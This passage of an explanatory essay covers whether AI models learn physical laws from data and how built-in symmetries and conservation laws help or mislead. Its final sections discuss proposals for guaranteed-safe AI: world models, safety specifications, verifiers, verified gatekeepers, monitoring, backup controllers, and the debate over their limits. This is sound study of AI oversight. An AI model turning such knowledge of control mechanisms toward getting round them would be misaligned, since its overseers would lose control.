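People did far better than the models, even though the models' scores come from their best runs. These results date from August 2025, so newer models may have closed some of the gap. On the original IntPhys, Cosmos, a generator that predicts an autoencoder's compressed video, did almost as well as V-JEPA 2. This also weakens the case for joint-embedding predictors, since it shows that predicting a learned representation is not the only way to acquire this knowledge.

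### What the orbit probe can show

Vafa and colleagues' transformer, described at the start, predicted planetary positions accurately without learning the law of gravitation. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes the test they used, called an inductive bias probe. Researchers train the finished model a little further on a small dataset that obeys a chosen law, then examine its answers where the data don't determine them. Repeating this with many small datasets shows which kind of rule the model tends to follow.

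For example, suppose that in the new data the force on a planet is 1 unit at distance 1 and 0.25 at distance 2. At distance 4, Newton's inverse-square law gives 0.0625. An exponential curve through the same two points gives about 0.016, and a straight line gives −1.25, which would push the planet away from the sun. A model that had learned to predict orbits using gravity should favour the inverse-square value. The orbit model consistently failed to apply Newton's mechanics to new tasks of this kind.

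The probe shows that a model can predict accurately without tending to use the underlying law on other tasks, which matters to anyone who plans to adapt such a model to a new problem. But a model that fails the probe may still have learned something general. Kepler's ellipses predict orbits without any forces, and a model that had learned them would fail a test for Newton's law. Nor does a failure rule out that training on prediction can lead to the law, since Liu, Sanborn and colleagues' modified transformer came to represent forces. The extra training could also hide something the model had learned. Passing the probe would be limited evidence too, because it would cover only the law and the tasks that the researchers thought to try. And the orbit model took coordinates as input, so its failure is weak evidence about video models.

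### A pendulum learned from video

The strongest evidence against Kang and colleagues' conclusion comes from generators already trained on general video. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained six of them further, including two recent world models (Cosmos3-Nano and Kandinsky), on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model received the ceiling's motion and had to generate the lamp's. The training loss contained no equation of motion. Before this extra training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

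A real pendulum takes slightly longer to swing when the swing is wider. For a swing of θ radians to either side, the period is approximately

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16),

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing. A swing of 60 degrees therefore takes about 7% longer than one of 10 degrees. The effect is hard to learn from these videos because most of the swings are small, and it accounts for only 0.74% of the lamp's squared movement. Yet after seeing two seconds of a real swing, five of the six models lengthened the period by roughly the right amount.

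The best model, Wan, also extrapolated. The training pendulums had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and Li and colleagues tested it at 0.70 and 1.76. Copying the nearest training case would have made the length wrong by 14–17%. Wan's swings corresponded to lengths outside the training range every time, with a median error of at most 6.3%.

The difference from Kang and colleagues' results probably comes from Wan's earlier training on general video, since Kang and colleagues trained all their generators from scratch. Li and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the lamp videos. These had about half of Wan's error on ordinary cases, but their lengths extrapolated correctly in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. Every training video had one lamp, and when a scene contained three, these two models merged them into one. The lamp test was also a milder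 extrapolation than Kang and colleagues' test, where some of the balls that sped up were moving at less than half the slowest training speed.

Learning the law did not make the models reliable. When they started from a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only Wan reproduced the longer period, and only in three of four sets of runs. HunyuanVideo's lamp hung motionless in mid-air. In three other models the swings mostly grew, so the lamp gained energy with nothing pushing it, like the ball on the table earlier. Brief events were also a problem. When a version of Wan was trained on a block rocking on the floor, the block in its videos lost only 31% as much speed at each impact as it should have.

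Long videos add another source of error because the model generates two seconds at a time, starting each piece from the end of the previous one. Replacing the model's own earlier frames with true ones removed 61–76% of the error in the lamp's horizontal position. Advancing in shorter steps also made the lamp in Wan's videos lose energy up to twice as fast, so its apparent friction depended on a software setting.

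Li and colleagues also compared Wan with the explicit equation of motion. With the correct pendulum length, the equation's error was 11.5 millimetres and Wan's was about 38. With a wrong length, the equation's error rose to between 175 and 214 millimetres, while Wan's hardly changed because it inferred the length from the image. An engineer who can measure the length should use the equation, but Wan may do better if only a picture is available.

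### What the builders of world models propose

LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing world models that predict representations. He argues that generating every pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details. In his plan, a machine would use the learned model to predict the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. The model would learn physics from data, although the decision to predict representations is itself an inductive bias.

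Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet photograph collection, co-founded World Labs. The company's first product, Marble, generates three-dimensional scenes that people can explore. In a 2025 essay, "From Words to Worlds", Li called for models that keep a scene geometrically and physically consistent and predict how it changes when someone acts. She wants models to have more spatial structure than ordinary video generators, but expects them to learn mainly from large collections of images and video, supplemented by simulated data. Neither she nor LeCun proposes to program the laws of motion by hand, so on this point both are closer to Sutton than to the advocates of physics engines.

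Interactive world models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generate a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. Physics-IQ and IntPhys 2 don't test whether a model responds correctly to an action. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by halving, switching or stopping the earthquake partway through some videos. The lamp in Wan's videos responded accurately to 60 of 63 such changes, and the lamp in the weakest model's videos to 27. But the experiment covered only one kind of action, shaking a ceiling, out of the thousands that a robot or a player can take.

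Researchers disagree about whether models can ever learn physics from video alone. Motamed and colleagues are optimistic that predicting future frames could lead to a much better understanding of physics, but leave open whether models will also need to interact with the world. The title of an opinion paper, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), states the opposing view. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that current generators do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. It suggests that fixing this may require explicit physical knowledge, three-dimensional representations of scenes, or hybrids in which a simulation engine enforces physical laws while a diffusion model generates the images.

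## What a built-in guarantee covers, and what happens when the prior is wrong

Several video models in the previous section generated a lamp that gained energy with nothing pushing it. A model with conservation of energy built in can't produce that error. But people often overestimate what this guarantees because they confuse three claims: that the output obeys the law, that the output is accurate, and that the system is safe to use.

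### Obeying a law, being accurate and being safe

Suppose a chemist wants to know how long a reactive liquid can stay in a storage tank before it decomposes. She simulates it with an energy-based interatomic potential, which conserves its learned energy exactly even if that energy is wrong. To decompose, a molecule has to get over an energy barrier, and the rate of decomposition is proportional to

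exp(−B / kT),

where B is the height of the barrier and kT, the typical thermal energy, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. If the learned barrier is 0.1 electronvolts too high, the simulated reaction is too slow by a factor of exp(0.1/0.026), or about 47. A liquid that really lasts a week appears to last almost a year. Checking the simulation for energy drift would not reveal the error, because there is no drift.

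Accuracy doesn't require exact obedience either. PET learned rotation symmetry only approximately, yet it identified stable crystals about as well as the equivariant eSEN.

An accurate prediction does not make the tank safe either, because safety also depends on the tank, the operators and their procedures. The simulation may describe a pure liquid at room temperature, while the real tank stands in the sun or has rusty walls that speed up the reaction. And a poor prediction does no harm if the operators test the liquid every morning and act on the result.

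### When the built-in symmetry is false

A misspecified prior is built-in knowledge that is false, or only approximately true, of the case at hand. For example, a classifier that is invariant to 180-degree rotation has to give a printed 6 and a printed 9 the same label, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. In a set with equal numbers of 6s and 9s, whichever label it gives is wrong half the time, and more training data can't help. If 70% of the images are 6s, the best it can do is label every image "6" and be wrong on 30%.

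*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this reasoning into a lower limit on error. An invariant classifier must give an input and all its transformed copies the same label, so it does best by choosing the most common correct label in each such family. Its lowest possible error is the total probability of inputs with any other label. With ten equally common digits, 6 and 9 make up 20% of the data, so the limit is 10%.

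They tested this with a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections. The table shows the percentage of digits that this network and an ordinary convolutional network classified correctly.

| Digits and network | All digits | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, ordinary | 96.6 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 92.9 |
| Printed, invariant | 92.5 | 63.1 | 76.2 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Handwritten, ordinary | 98.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
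| Handwritten, invariant | 96.2 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 95.0 |

The invariant network scored slightly above the 90% that the theory allows on printed digits. Wang and colleagues suspect that in some fonts an upside-down 9 isn't quite a 6, which would let the network tell them apart. On handwritten digits, building in reflections hurt the network on 2 and 5, because a handwritten 2 flipped vertically looks like a 5. An engineer could easily miss this problem, which is separate from the familiar confusion between 6 and 9.

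Whether a symmetry helps depends on what the transformation does to each input. Wang and colleagues call the symmetry correct for an input if the transformed copy also occurs in the data and its true answer changes as the symmetry requires. The symmetry is incorrect if the copy occurs but its answer does not match, and extrinsic if the copy never occurs. For handwritten digits turned 180 degrees, the symmetry is correct for 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, because upside-down 4s don't occur in the data. The symmetry built into a single network can therefore be correct for some inputs, incorrect for others and extrinsic for the rest, in proportions that depend on the data.

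An extrinsic symmetry does not contradict the data, but it can still make a task harder. In one experiment, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace had different sets of grey shades, so the mirror image of a scene never occurred. A network with built-in mirror symmetry could tell left from right only by learning the shades, and it succeeded 71.5% of the time. An ordinary network could use position, and it succeeded 99.5% of the time.

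Extrinsic symmetry can also help. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which set out an earlier version of the three categories, argues that incorrect symmetry always harms learning but extrinsic symmetry may aid it. Cohen and Welling's photographs are probably an example, since building in quarter turns reduced the error even though they were mostly extrinsic.

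The two kinds of mismatch also differ in how easy they are to detect, which matters for trust. An incorrect symmetry keeps the training error high, so an engineer has a chance of noticing it. A false extrinsic symmetry can't be detected from the training data. Suppose a rotation-invariant network learns road signs from upright examples only, and fits them all perfectly. If someone later mounts a stop sign upside down, the network still gets it right. This is the benefit outside the training data that supporters of built-in symmetry promise. But if a sign with a left arrow is mounted upside down, the arrow points right, and the network still reads it as left.

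A model with a misspecified symmetry would do less damage if it reported low confidence where it can't know the answer. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses the same three categories to study how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a balanced set of 6s and 9s, an invariant network is equally inaccurate whether it reports 50% or 95% confidence, but users know how far to trust it only if it reports 50%.

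### A true symmetry and an unstable crystal

An exactly true symmetry can still produce a result the user doesn't want. An exactly symmetric model leaves titanium in its high-temperature, body-centred cubic structure even where that structure is unstable, whereas PET's slight asymmetry lets the atoms move out of it. The symmetric model correctly predicts zero force. The atoms are like a ball balanced on top of a hill, which has no net force on it and stays there until something disturbs it.

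Bigi and colleagues traced the disturbance in PET's case to a small error in the predicted stress, which varies slightly between directions that should be equivalent. The error distorts the repeating cell, and the crystal ends up close to a face-centred cubic structure. This is a better structure but not the best one, because titanium's most stable form at low temperature is hexagonal. Averaging the predictions over rotations and reflections only delayed this change, but removing the part of the forces that broke the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

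Researchers searching for stable materials want atoms to be able to leave an unstable symmetric structure, but those studying the high-temperature form of titanium want the atoms to stay in place. If the atoms can't leave, a symmetric model could present an unstable crystal as a finished result. A careful user can still discover the instability by calculating the crystal's vibrations. When Bigi and colleagues did this with the cubic structure held in place, the calculation correctly showed unstable vibrations.

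The titanium case is therefore weak evidence for leaving symmetry out. An engineer can help the search escape unstable structures by first shifting the atoms and stretching the cell slightly at random, which also works with an exactly symmetric model. The engineer controls the size of this push, whereas PET's push comes from its own errors and should shrink as the model improves.

### Laws that hold only approximately

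Many built-in laws are only approximately true. Suppose a pendulum loses 1% of its energy to friction on each swing. It has about 90% of its energy left after 10 swings and 37% after 100, but a Hamiltonian network predicts that it still has all of it. Assuming conservation is therefore reasonable for short predictions but not for long ones.

One remedy is to build in a weaker law that is true. For the pendulum, the engineer can add a friction term to the Hamiltonian equation for momentum:

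dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − c ∂H/∂p, with c never negative.

The same calculation that showed H to be constant now gives

dH/dt = −c (∂H/∂p)²,

which is never positive. The model can lose energy but can't create it, and training estimates c from the data. If there is no friction, c can go to zero and exact conservation returns. For a robot, a further term adds the work done by the motors. These models would still rule out a lamp that swings higher and higher by itself.

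Open systems need similar treatment. Wind carries air into and out of a valley, so a weather model for one valley should enforce a budget instead of holding the amount of air constant. In a budget, the change in the amount equals what enters minus what leaves.

Symmetries can also fail because the model's input leaves out part of the system. Suppose a molecule sits between two charged plates. Its energy is −1 when it points along the electric field and +1 when it points the other way, and both occur equally often. A rotation-invariant model that receives only the molecule does best by predicting 0, which gives an average squared error of 1. This error is Wang and colleagues' limit for numerical predictions, the variance of the true values among an input's transformed copies. Giving the model the field's direction as well makes the symmetry exact again, because rotating the molecule and the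 field together leaves the energy unchanged.

Sometimes nobody knows the correct weaker law, and the engineer has to let the data decide how far to depart from the simple one. One design, known as a residual pathway prior, gives each layer of a network a symmetric part and an unconstrained part, and makes training favour the symmetric part. A simple case shows the effect. A ship's designers expect it to turn equally tightly to the left and right, but the propeller's rotation makes the left-hand circle smaller by D metres on average. If the model's estimate of the difference is d, training minimises

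n(d − D)² + κd²,

where n is the number of trials and κ is the strength of the preference for symmetry. The minimum is at d = nD/(n + κ). With D at 10 metres and κ at 16, four trials give an estimated difference of 2 metres, and 144 trials give 9. The symmetry fills in for missing data and gives way as evidence builds up.

A loosened constraint can also let a model ignore small changes but not large ones, which an exact constraint can't do. A digit tilted by 30 degrees keeps its label, so an engineer might want a classifier that ignores only small tilts. But if the classifier is exactly invariant to 30-degree turns, six of them in a row don't change its output either, even though they add up to 180 degrees and turn a 6 into a 9. Training on slightly tilted digits avoids this, because the learned invariance is only approximate and can fade as the tilt grows.

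A flexible model loses the guarantee and may also learn flaws in the data. Bigi and colleagues point out that many quantum-mechanical programs calculate on a grid of points, which slightly breaks the symmetry under shifts and rotations. A flexible potential trained on such calculations could learn the effect of the grid, whereas an exactly symmetric one would not. The engineer still has to judge whether a departure from the law comes from nature or from the measuring instrument.

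### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for explicit models aims to guarantee the safety of entire AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a serious fault and conditions may change after the tests. They propose adding a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to put an upper limit on the probability that the system violates it.

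Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of the chemist's tank. The world model might contain equations for the reaction and the flow of heat, a range of possible weather and a failure rate for the pump. The specification might require the chance of the liquid exceeding 60°C in a year to be below one in a million. The verifier has to show that the controller meets this limit under everything the world model allows. The controller can be a network trained end to end that nobody understands, because the proof doesn't depend on how the controller was made.

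This arrangement moves the choice between built-in and learned knowledge to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, followed in ascending order by learned models that people can test against scientific ones, models that experts have fully audited, and models proved consistent with fundamental physics. The researchers think a world model may be easier to understand than the AI system it helps to check, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays well.

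A proof about the world model applies to the real tank only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets the specification within the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, the guarantee is about 92% for a day but only 7% for 30 days. Guaranteeing 99% for a year would require an ε of about one in three billion. These guarantees are lower limits, and many errors in a model do no harm, but a long guarantee still requires a very small ε. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period at a time, monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trusted backup controller ready to take over.

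### Can anyone model people and society?

The main objection is that no adequate world model exists for the dangers that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the proposal, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this ruled out only certain faults in the code. By the essay's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

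Living things are much harder to model than a spacecraft. The essay cites a 2022 simulation of a single very simple cell, which covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and they are more complicated. To prove that a chatbot's answer will never mislead anyone, the modeller would need to know who might read it and what they would do next. Measuring the starting state is also hard. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics is not enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics don't supply.

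In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool, argues that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it valid. To account for people, they propose listing possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This can work when physical limits on behaviour are enough to prove safety. A car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 2 seconds. If nobody nearby can run faster than 5 metres per second, the car can protect everyone more than 10 metres from its path without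 predicting what any of them will do, and it has to slow down for anyone closer. The method helps little with a chatbot, because the things readers might do with an answer include terrible ones, so almost no useful answer would pass.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans must live in a world predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee has to cover every route, not just the one predictable route a harmful plan needs to succeed. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't read or check.

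Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage, because a regulator can't challenge an assumption about the pump's failure rate if it is hidden in a network's training data, but a written assumption can still be false.

Part of the dispute is about which guarantee to judge. The essay criticises the idea of proving that any given DNA sequence is harmless, and Dalrymple and colleagues list something close to this among their examples. But they also suggest more modest goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Proving this is much closer to checking software against a list and doesn't require simulating a human body, but the guarantee wouldn't cover pathogens missing from the list.

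### What has been built by 2026

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in important industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since dropped its machine-learning strand. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. Ammann now directs the programme and reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million for that strand went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers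 less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

This is a much smaller goal than modelling society, but it has a better record. Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified software components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a piloted helicopter. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a smaller example that combines proof with learning. A network learned to add numbers, software extracted its method as ordinary code, and a verification tool proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. What people want from an AI system can rarely be specified as briefly and exactly as addition.

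Ammann hopes to use learned certificates for physical systems. A certificate might be a function that assigns a number to every state of a power grid, such that the controller always lowers the number until the grid is stable. Finding such a function is hard, so a neural network searches for it, and a small trusted program checks the result. The check would apply to equations that describe the grid, so it could not remove any mismatch between those equations and the real grid.

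As AI systems produce more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is also meant to cover scientific models of the climate, epidemics and economies, where causes are uncertain. Ammann suggests that the verifier may have to check these models for consistency instead of correctness.
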